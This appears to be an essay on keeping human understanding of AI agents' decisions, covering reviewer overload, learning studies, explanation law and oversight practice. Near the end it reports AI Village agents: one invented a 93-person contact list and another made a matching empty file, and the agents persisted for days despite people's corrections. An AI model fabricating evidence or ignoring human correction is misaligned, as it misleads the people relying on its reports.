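The companies that build the models already have more output than people can comfortably read. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects figures that the companies have published about themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. Anthropic says that in August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did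 most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the result.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, describes a stage of adoption at which hundreds to thousands of agents run at once and people step in only when something looks wrong. He says Anthropic is one step short of it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee says that on some days everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These remarks don't show how common the experience is, and Bodkin and colleagues chose them to support a proposal, but the speakers work at companies where people know these systems best.

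### When review becomes approval

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence. It analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before they merge it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

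The company nearly doubled its output in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. Each reviewer also handled twice as many pull requests, and the additional ones were larger. Within months of the order, automated tools reviewed more changes than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. For example, a reviewer with two hours a day for eight changes could spend 15 minutes on each. With sixteen changes, she would have seven and a half minutes for each, and more code to read.

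The company's rates of reversing changes or fixing them after merging stayed flat. This is good evidence that quality did not collapse, and the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. But both rates count only faults that somebody noticed. They don't measure whether anyone could explain the code, and a team might not discover that nobody could until it had to make a difficult change. He and colleagues also chose an unusually favourable case, a company that gave its developers commercial AI tools without usage limits.

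Studies of open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect, have found that much AI-generated code gets no explicit review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most of their AI-assisted pull requests without any, perhaps because many involved easy tasks. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. It also cites Zhong and colleagues, who analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Reviewers who do engage with AI code may therefore examine it fairly closely.

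Reviewers have little incentive to look closely when most decisions are right. Suppose 2 per cent of the insurer's decisions are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything unread makes the right call 98 per cent of the time. A careful reviewer who catches half of the errors, and never rejects a good decision, makes the right call 99 per cent of the time. Their manager would hardly notice that difference but would certainly notice that the careful reviewer was slower. Both reviewers' approvals look the same in the record, although a decision the careful reviewer approved is about half as likely to be wrong.

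The pressure also changes what a reviewer looks for. With 30 seconds for a claim, she can see whether the outcome looks normal, but she can't follow the reasons behind it. A refusal that cites a real clause and a fraud score above the threshold looks normal, so she would probably have approved Hallam's. She might do better if she expected to answer for her decision. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

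Approval without comprehension can still be useful, since a hurried reviewer might stop a payment of £94,000 on a claim for £9,400, and her signature shows whom to ask. Bodkin and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they call such approval meaningless. But her signature is not evidence that she understood the reason for the decision. If a court asks why she approved a refusal, she may have nothing to add to the sentence that the payment agent wrote.

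### Experiments on AI help and learning

If Storey is right, people who let AI do a task will understand the result less well. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial with 52 programmers. The programmers had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once, and had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an AI assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request. The assistant was based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

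The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). Anthropic, which employs Tamkin, gives the averages as 50 and 67 per cent in its account of the trial, but the difference in points is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The chart in the same account shows roughly 50 and 65 per cent, which fits the points better. The gap is large either way, and it was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill a reviewer of AI output most needs. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

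How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. Four participants who had it write all the code averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin also tested people within minutes of the task, on something they had just encountered. An experienced claims handler who delegates familiar work might lose much less understanding.

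Other trials have conflicting results on whether AI help harms learning overall. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes found that students who had access to AI did better on a later test without it, and that a smaller gain remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of this research, puts their gain at 0.27 standard deviations among 211 participants. It also reports trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations.

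The details of these trials conflict less than their headline results. Contractor and Reyes found the gains mainly among students who had the assistant explain concepts. Students who had it write text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In the larger set of trials, the people harmed were mainly those who asked for solutions instead of hints. An employee who only approves an agent's finished decision is much more like the people who asked for solutions than those who asked for hints.

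### Explanations and over-reliance

A good explanation beside each decision may not make up for the reader's lack of practice. In 2021, before AI agents were widespread, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were, on tasks such as judging the tone of product reviews. Adding explanations to the advice did not make people's final answers more accurate. It made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

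In the same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for instance by having them make their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance, but participants liked them less. Lindley and colleagues also note that such designs put an extra burden on people.

The other possibility is to give people the explanation and withhold the answer. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) tested this in an experiment with 221 participants. Those who saw an AI explanation without a recommendation had to make the decision themselves. They scored 0.342 on the study's measure of learning, against 0.138 for those who received only minimal feedback on their answers. A repeat with 270 participants supported the result. An explanation can evidently teach people something if they have to use it, but people who are asked to approve a finished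 decision do not need to use it.

All of these experiments used short tasks with a single piece of advice. An AI agent's run may have sixty steps, so someone reading its record has even less chance of checking an explanation against what happened. Readers may also mistake a fluent explanation for a sound one, as the raters in Vineis and colleagues' study sometimes did. That study did not test whether the explanations led people to make worse decisions.

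### Relying on what others know

None of this would matter much if organisations could do without understanding, and in one sense they always have. In his 1985 paper "Epistemic Dependence", the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to think someone else has it. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced the result alone. If a person had to master all the evidence to know the result, nobody would know it. Hardwig preferred to say either that people can know things by trusting others, or that the group knows what no member does.

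An insurer's claims director likewise relies on actuaries, plumbers and payment engineers whose work she could not check. Storey agrees that software development has never required one person to understand an entire system. Why, then, should anyone expect people to understand agents' work more fully?

This is a good argument against requiring one employee to understand a whole workflow, but even strict proposals do not require that. Bodkin and colleagues want the people responsible for a piece of AI research to be able, as a group, to explain its key aspects, but they do not expect anyone to explain what happens inside the model.

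People are not especially reliable about their own reasons, which weakens the usual argument that a human specialist differs from an agent because others can question her. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right and praised its quality, and none of them mentioned its position. A language model that explained itself this way in a hint experiment would count as unfaithful. An agent is also easier to reach than most specialists and will answer as many questions as people ask.

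Questioning a specialist is still worth more when she has the kind of theory that Naur described. The original compiler group could assess new proposals because they knew more than they had written down. Hallam's policy agent could no doubt produce an answer about a joint that failed overnight, perhaps a correct one, but unlike a claims handler who had read the invoice, it could not tell anyone that the overnight failure was recorded there.

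Testing could give the insurer a sound reason to rely on its agents, but it would not explain individual decisions. The insurer could run the agents on 10,000 old claims and measure their accuracy better than it has ever measured its staff's, so it might see no need to question them. Even if the agents were right 98 per cent of the time, Hallam would still not know why her claim was refused. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, because experience showed that they did. But an anaesthetist can say why she gave a particular drug to a particular patient, even if she cannot explain how it acts on the brain.

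Specialists can also bear responsibility, whereas an agent has no licence or livelihood to lose. This part of the reply is weaker than it seems, because the insurer can accept liability in the agent's place, although the insurer would not learn why Hallam's claim failed by paying her. Employing people also doesn't guarantee that anyone understands a decision, since people wrote Naur's dead programs and then moved on.

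Hardwig's argument requires the chain of trust to end with someone who has the evidence. Each part of the physics experiment presumably had at least one author among the 99 who could have defended it. The employee who takes Hallam's call trusts her supervisor, the supervisor trusts the manager who approved the workflow, and the manager trusts the engineers who built it. The engineers trust the policy agent to determine correctly what corrosion means for a claim, but nobody at the insurer has checked whether it does.

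## What the law requires an explanation to do

Legislators and courts require explanations for some decisions. Where they do, a company like Hallam's insurer can't decide that its agents are right often enough that nobody needs to understand why they refused a claim like hers. Legislators and courts have also had to decide what counts as an explanation, and some have ruled that a complete record does not count as one.

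### A refused phone contract in Vienna

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The company relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, which rated her as unable to pay. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about how the assessment worked.

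The firm went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected everything beyond what it had already told CK. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight, and had sent her a score that made her credit look very good. A federal court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. But the City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, found that the firm had met its duty, although it had provided nothing new.

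CK sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the firm should hand over CK's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check hers.

The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, for guidance, and it ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The judgment interprets Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The judges held that someone in CK's position has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. They determined what the explanation must contain from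 its purpose, which is to help people use their GDPR right to contest such decisions. People can't do that properly without understanding the reasons.

A complex formula therefore fails the test, and so does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. By the same standard, an insurer could not explain a decision to a customer by sending her the sixty entries of a trace. A firm also cannot excuse itself by saying that its process is too complicated to explain. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. The national court still has to decide the dispute, according to the Court's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

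An answer of that kind is close to Miller's contrastive explanation. In Hallam's case, the insurer would have paid if the policy agent had seen the word "overnight" and dropped the exclusion. It would also have paid if the correct date had brought her fraud score down to 0.6 or less. She could act on either fact, but neither is in the trace. Somebody would have to rerun the claim with those details changed to establish them.

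The explanation must also describe the principles "actually applied", so a plausible account composed afterwards would not meet the standard. Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK information that pointed to the opposite of the real result, and the judges held that the company must explain the difference. The judgment concerned a scoring system, and it is less clear what "principles actually applied" means for a language model whose written rationale may omit what influenced it. An insurer that had tested the rationale by rerunning the claim would probably be in a stronger position than one that had only copied it into a letter.

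The judges ruled that a firm that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The formula can therefore be useful evidence for a court even if it explains little to CK.

Hallam lives in Britain, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU and has since amended it. British courts may take the 2025 judgment into account but do not have to follow it. British law does give people the right to be informed about significant automated decisions, to obtain human intervention and to contest the result.

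### Logs, oversight and explanation in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers and deployers. Providers develop a system, or have it developed, and market it or put it to use under their own name. Deployers are the organisations that use it. A company that builds an agentic workflow for its own use can be both. Most of the duties relevant to explanation apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, while Annex I covers AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Household insurance claims are in neither annex, so these duties would not have helped Hallam even if she lived in the EU. They would cover Herbert, the manager who rejected April on a system's advice.

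The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording. Article 12 requires providers to ensure that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article does not list explaining a decision to the person it affects as a purpose of the logs, and it does not require them to include a rationale. It specifies minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits.

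Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. These requirements come much closer to requiring understanding than a duty to keep logs does. But an overseer might correctly interpret a fraud score of 0.62 as slightly above the threshold without knowing that a wrong date had raised it.

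Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who has 30 seconds for each decision arguably lacks support, though the article does not mention time. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system under Annex III makes or helps to make decisions about them. They must keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If a customer complains after that period, the firm may already have deleted the relevant logs.

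Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision about them based on a high-risk system's output. Under the European Commission's current text, published as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the system must be listed in Annex III, and systems for critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

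The GDPR right that CK used covers decisions made by software alone. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person takes part, but it applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. April could therefore ask for an explanation even though Herbert made the final choice. How far back the explanation must go is uncertain. "The payment agent found a probable exclusion and a high fraud score" might count as the main elements of a refusal, although it leaves out the mistake that the refusal was based on. The Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs' *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025) includes a chapter on how companies can respond to such requests.

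Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 14 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty | Annex III systems | Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Make automatic logs possible | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
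| 14 | Provider | Make effective oversight possible | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers and keep logs | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain decisions on request | 2 August 2026 on its face, but probably 2 December 2027 in practice | Not covered |

Article 86 is in another chapter, and the legislators left it at the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, the right probably covers no systems, though a court might read the dates differently.

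If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Companies often change agentic workflows by adding tools or replacing the model, so many systems could soon lose this exemption. The amended article does not specify whether a new model alone counts as a significant change in design.

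### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Citing internal policy or saying that she fell short of the qualifying score is not enough.

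The regulation's official commentary shows how a lender can find the reasons in a scoring system. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant received 5 points for length of employment and 30 for income, while those who only just passed averaged 20 and 32. She fell 15 points short on length of employment and 2 on income, so length of employment is the principal reason. The lender must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see why it bears on her ability to repay.

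This duty is narrower than the one in CK's case. The lender can write "length of employment" without saying how long would have been enough or why it matters, and according to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually used. If Hallam had been applying for credit, a letter citing a standard reason from a list that played no part in the decision would have broken the rule.

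In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, concluded in a circular on complex algorithms that a lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. Failing to understand its own method is no defence, the Bureau added. In a second circular, in September 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on its sample form when the real reason was something else. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects in May 2025. However, circulars only interpret the law, and a lender would owe the reasons under the Act and Regulation B even without them.

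Comparing points works because a traditional scorecard adds up separate factors. An agentic workflow that passes summaries between language models has no points to compare. A lender could change one fact at a time and rerun the application, but a refusal may depend on two facts together, as Hallam's did. If the circular's reading is right and the lender cannot find the principal reasons, it should not use the workflow to refuse credit.

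### Reasons written after the decision

American courts have a separate rule about when an official body must have had the reasons for its decision. The rule comes from a dispute over the reorganisation of a utility company, Federal Water Service Corporation. The company's managers, including members of the Chenery family, bought preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering the reorganisation plans. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other investors. It relied on earlier court decisions about the duties of people in positions of trust.

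In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that the court decisions the SEC had relied on did not support its order. The SEC's lawyers argued that its experience of company reorganisations justified the result. The justices would not consider this argument because the SEC had not based its order on that experience. A court must judge an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, even if better ones exist. The SEC then reconsidered the case, reached the same result and gave its experience as the reason. The Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947.

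The rule binds federal agencies, not private insurers. Suppose an agency uses an agentic workflow to refuse a disability benefit, the applicant sues, and the agency then asks a model to write a justification from the file. Any new ground in that text carries no more weight than a new argument from the agency's lawyers. The agency may expand on the reason it originally gave, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents*, a 2020 case about young immigrants. It may also make a new decision and give new reasons, which the applicant can then challenge.

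An agency that uses AI agents must therefore decide which text states its reasons. A trace may hold dozens of rationales from different agents, some inconsistent with each other, and a court could hardly treat them all as the agency's position. If no official adopts one when the agency makes its decision, the agency may have no reason to defend later. A summary that a model writes when the decision is made is safer than one written after someone sues, provided an official has checked it and the agency issues it as its reason.

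An agency's stated reason could satisfy *Chenery* without being the real one, as long as it was on file at the time and justified the decision. Courts normally examine the grounds an agency gave and avoid asking what its officials privately thought. One exception came in 2019, when the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed that the department had contrived it. But a claimant would need unusually good evidence to show that a reason was contrived, and a model's chain of thought might not provide it. The credit rules and the judgment in CK's case are stricter, since both require an explanation to give the factors the firm really used.

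### Managers who answer for a whole process

Financial regulators have instead decided in advance who must answer when a firm breaks a rule. Britain introduced its senior managers regime for banks in 2016 and later extended it to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can take action against her, but it must show that she did not take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent the breach.

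Outsourcing does not remove this responsibility. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many of them could not access their money. Another company in TSB's group ran the system and relied on many subcontractors. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB managed the outsourcing properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

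The regulator did not need Abarca to explain each failed login. Similarly, the manager responsible for claims at Hallam's insurer might have to show who tested the handoffs, what they found and what she did about it. She would be accounting to a regulator for how she ran the process, but Hallam wants an answer about one decision.

The senior manager's position is harder when they remain responsible for an outcome but lack the evidence to understand it. TechRadar's *Financial Services' next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, an opinion article by a manager at the automation company UiPath, points out that compliance staff may understand the policy, engineers the model and operations staff the customer's journey, while a supplier runs part of the infrastructure. This diagnosis is plausible, although UiPath has an interest in it because it sells software to make such workflows visible.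 The article also says that the House of Commons Treasury Committee called in January for clearer guidance on senior managers' responsibilities for AI. Until regulators provide it, managers have to guess which steps count as reasonable.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed more specific guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. Boards and senior managers would oversee the risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. Controls on matters such as explainability, human oversight and suppliers would depend on the rating. Such guidelines are not binding law in Singapore, but the regulator considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's risk. A senior manager could at least use the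 inventory to see which workflows she has to answer for, but to explain a single decision, she would still need the records and someone who could interpret them.

### The duty to explain and the evidence

Those records may belong to another company. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis for the privacy association IAPP, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot argue that EU law increasingly makes clear which organisation must explain a decision, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence to do so. The company that uses a system, its software supplier, the cloud provider and the model's developer may each have part of it.

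Companies often log what goes into an outside AI service and what comes back but, according to Jankov and Piernot, often fail to log the model's version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, the settings and thresholds, and any processing of the output. Suppliers also update or replace their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. If Hallam's insurer rents its policy agent and the supplier has since changed the model, the insurer can't reliably establish whether the word "overnight" would have saved her claim, because rerunning the claim would test the new model instead of the one used to refuse it.

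The AI Act only partly closes this gap. Providers and deployers must keep only the automatic logs they control, so logs held by another supplier may fall outside both duties. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The European Parliament and Council added this duty to the list of those whose breach can lead to a fine. But the agreement protects the provider. A deployer that owes someone an explanation under Article 86 has the instructions for use, which must help it interpret the output where applicable, and whatever else it negotiated in its contract. A small insurer may have little power to get more from a large supplier.

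EU judges have dealt with the split another way, by imposing the duty on the company that has the evidence. The phone company refused CK, but only Dun & Bradstreet knew how it had produced her score. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that the Court of Justice had already ruled on credit scores in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract with someone. One of the judges' concerns was that the law would otherwise leave a gap in people's protection, because the company that rejects them usually cannot explain the score.

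This solution suits a chain in which one company's score largely determines the decision. Hallam's fraud score would not have stopped the payment without the probable exclusion. If outside companies had supplied both results, each could have explained its own without knowing about the other's. The insurer combined the results, so it would still have to explain the combination, and would need evidence from both suppliers to do so.

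### Paying without understanding

Some people would say that none of this matters much if the organisation has to pay for its mistakes. Jake Moffatt's case against Air Canada is an example. After his grandmother died in 2022, he asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused his claim.

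In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, after its chatbot gave a wrong answer. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and nobody established why it had given the wrong answer, but the tribunal did not need this information to find the airline liable.

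This kind of liability helps customers, who can win with a screenshot and the airline's published policy. If Moffatt had needed to explain the chatbot's error, he would probably have lost, and an expert would have cost far more than C$812. This kind of liability also lets the company choose how to fix the problem, and the company knows its business better than a tribunal does. An airline can stop a chatbot from discussing fares without finding out what went wrong.

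The incentive is weaker when most people do not complain. Suppose the insurer's habit of shortening invoices causes 100 wrong refusals a year, each worth £9,400. It owes those customers £940,000. If ten of them complain and win, it pays £94,000 and keeps £846,000. Even if all 100 complained and won, it would pay only what it already owed, plus the cost of handling the complaints. If one customer in ten complains, a court would have to award each complainant ten times the value of the claim to remove the insurer's gain. Few insurers would plan to profit this way, but one in this position has little financial reason to look for the fault. Fines and lost customers can change that if somebody notices the pattern.

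Legislators can also put a company at a disadvantage in court simply because it cannot explain its system. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to produce. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a wrongly refused insurance claim would not normally qualify.

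Compensation also does not let the customer contest the reason. If the insurer paid Hallam to end her complaint, its file might still record a probable slow leak and a suspicious claim, and those entries could affect her next application for insurance. Money would have helped CK even less. She had lost a contract worth €10 a month, and a small payment would have left Dun & Bradstreet free to give the next company the same assessment.

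## How organisations can keep people able to explain agents' decisions

If Ruth Hallam's insurer wants someone to be able to answer her when she rings, it has to prepare beforehand. Seven practices would help. The insurer would choose which decisions a person must understand, put someone in charge of them, design the information that person receives, and have a short brief written before the agents act. It would then check that the person can explain a decision, limit their workload, and let a customer's complaint change the workflow as well as the individual claim. Hospitals, airlines and software teams have tried versions of several of these practices. The full sequence is an untested proposal for agentic workflows, so the case for it rests largely on evidence from other kinds of work.

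### Official guidance in Australia and Singapore

Two recent documents cover many of the same topics. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out controls for organisations whose agents work together. Australia's industry department paid the Gradient Institute to write the report, which does not commit the government to any policy. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), includes case studies from companies that use agents.

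| | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| How the document is organised | Three tiers, by how much common governance binds the agents | Four areas: limiting risk, human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities |
| Actions that need a person | High-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual, plus any that the user chooses |
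| Response to overloaded reviewers | Set a maximum workload and slow the agents if they exceed it | Keep approval requests short and let automated monitoring share the work |
| Check on human review | Plant known errors, and ask reviewers to reconstruct finished workflows | Track how often reviewers overrule agents and how quickly they respond |

In the first Australian tier, one organisation governs all the agents, as Hallam's insurer does. In the second, several organisations' agents work under agreed rules, as they would if the insurer's agents exchanged documents with a repair company's. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. An organisation can leave the first tier without noticing. If Hallam had used an AI agent to file her claim, the workflow would have included an agent the insurer does not govern. The insurer can order its own staff to explain a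 decision, but it would need a contract to get an explanation from the repair company.

### Sorting decisions by the harm a mistake would do

An insurer cannot have people study 10,000 decisions a day, so it has to choose which ones they study. Dayos, an automation company headquartered in Singapore, told IMDA how it made this choice for its own IT help desk. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer later audits a sample. Another 30 per cent need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. Dayos reports how much it saved on software licences but not how often the agent makes mistakes.

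The same scoring could go wrong at the insurer, which might rate a refusal as reversible because it can pay later. It will do so only if the customer objects, and Hallam may have to live without a kitchen in the meantime. IMDA's list of risk factors includes the task, the agent's powers and the reversibility of its actions, but has no separate entry for who bears the harm. The insurer should add one, and ask whether that person would notice a mistake and could cope while waiting for a correction.

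On that basis, most refusals need more human understanding than most payments. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 daily decisions are refusals. At 27 minutes each, the insurer would need 34 full-time readers. If it closely read only refusals above £5,000, and there were 120 a day, it would need seven. But a limit based only on money would miss some of the worst cases, because a £400 refusal may do more harm to a customer with no savings than a £9,400 refusal does to a landlord with forty flats.

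Sorting cases for human review also fails when it relies on the agents' own signals, such as confidence scores. The policy agent gave its mistaken exclusion a confidence of 0.81, so a person would probably not have reviewed Hallam's claim. The insurer therefore has to have people check a sample of the cases it has classed as safe.

### Naming a person who can stop the workflow

Reid and colleagues recommend giving every agent a named owner who oversees its setup and behaviour. They also want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, pause the workflow, withdraw access to tools, or return the work to people. The named owner at the insurer would need to understand both household insurance and the workflow, have time set aside for questions, and have the power to suspend the rule that combines a probable exclusion with a fraud score.

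Staff at the American trading firm Knight Capital had the power to change its trading system, but this did little good because they did not know what was wrong with it. On 1 August 2012, obsolete code on one of the firm's eight servers began making unintended trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When Knight's engineers tried to fix the problem, they removed new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made matters worse.

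Knowing about a problem without having the effective authority to get it fixed can be just as dangerous. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members mentioned the falling fuel level but did not press the point hard enough. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains junior crew to challenge captains and captains to listen. Reviews have found that it improves attitudes and teamwork, but crashes are so rare that researchers find it hard to show that the training prevents them.

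An owner is expensive because she has to be a specialist with spare time, and she needs a deputy for when she is away. Large organisations may prefer to divide the job. PwC Singapore has a system of three agents that drafts sections of reports, and divides responsibility for it among the owner of the use case, a technology risk team, the developers and the specialists who approve the text. This works only if one of these people or teams can bring the others together quickly.

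The owner may also lose her skill if she only supervises. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving some decisions for people. The insurer, for example, might give its claims owner a few complete files each week before any agent has worked on them.

### Designing what reaches that person

Even a capable owner can judge only the information she is shown. Liu uses the term "interface organisation" for the designed arrangement that connects agents' work with people's work. It specifies which outputs may enter the human workflow, what evidence must accompany them, what uncertainty the system must disclose, what the agents may do, which traces the organisation keeps and where a person must decide. Liu has not tested the idea with people and says field studies are still needed.

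Under the arrangement, Hallam's insurer might let a refusal leave the system only with the original invoice attached. The file would show that the policy agent had seen a shortened version and inferred the slow leak from one phrase. It would also include the rules that the payment agent may refuse a claim but not change the grounds for refusal, and that a person must decide whenever the speed of a leak is in doubt.

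Reid and colleagues describe an episode that shows why the origin of each item matters. In mid-2025, four agents in a public experiment called the AI Village were organising an event. One of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A label recording which agent had created the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a real contact list.

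The best evidence that a structured handover can help people comes from medicine. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues published a study of 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals that treat children. The hospitals had trained their junior doctors to hand over patients in a set order: how ill the patient is, a summary, what the next doctor must do, and what might go wrong. The receiving doctor then repeated the main points back. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent and preventable harm by 30 per cent, while handovers took about as long as before. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, and the hospitals introduced several measures at once, so it cannot show how much the set order contributed.

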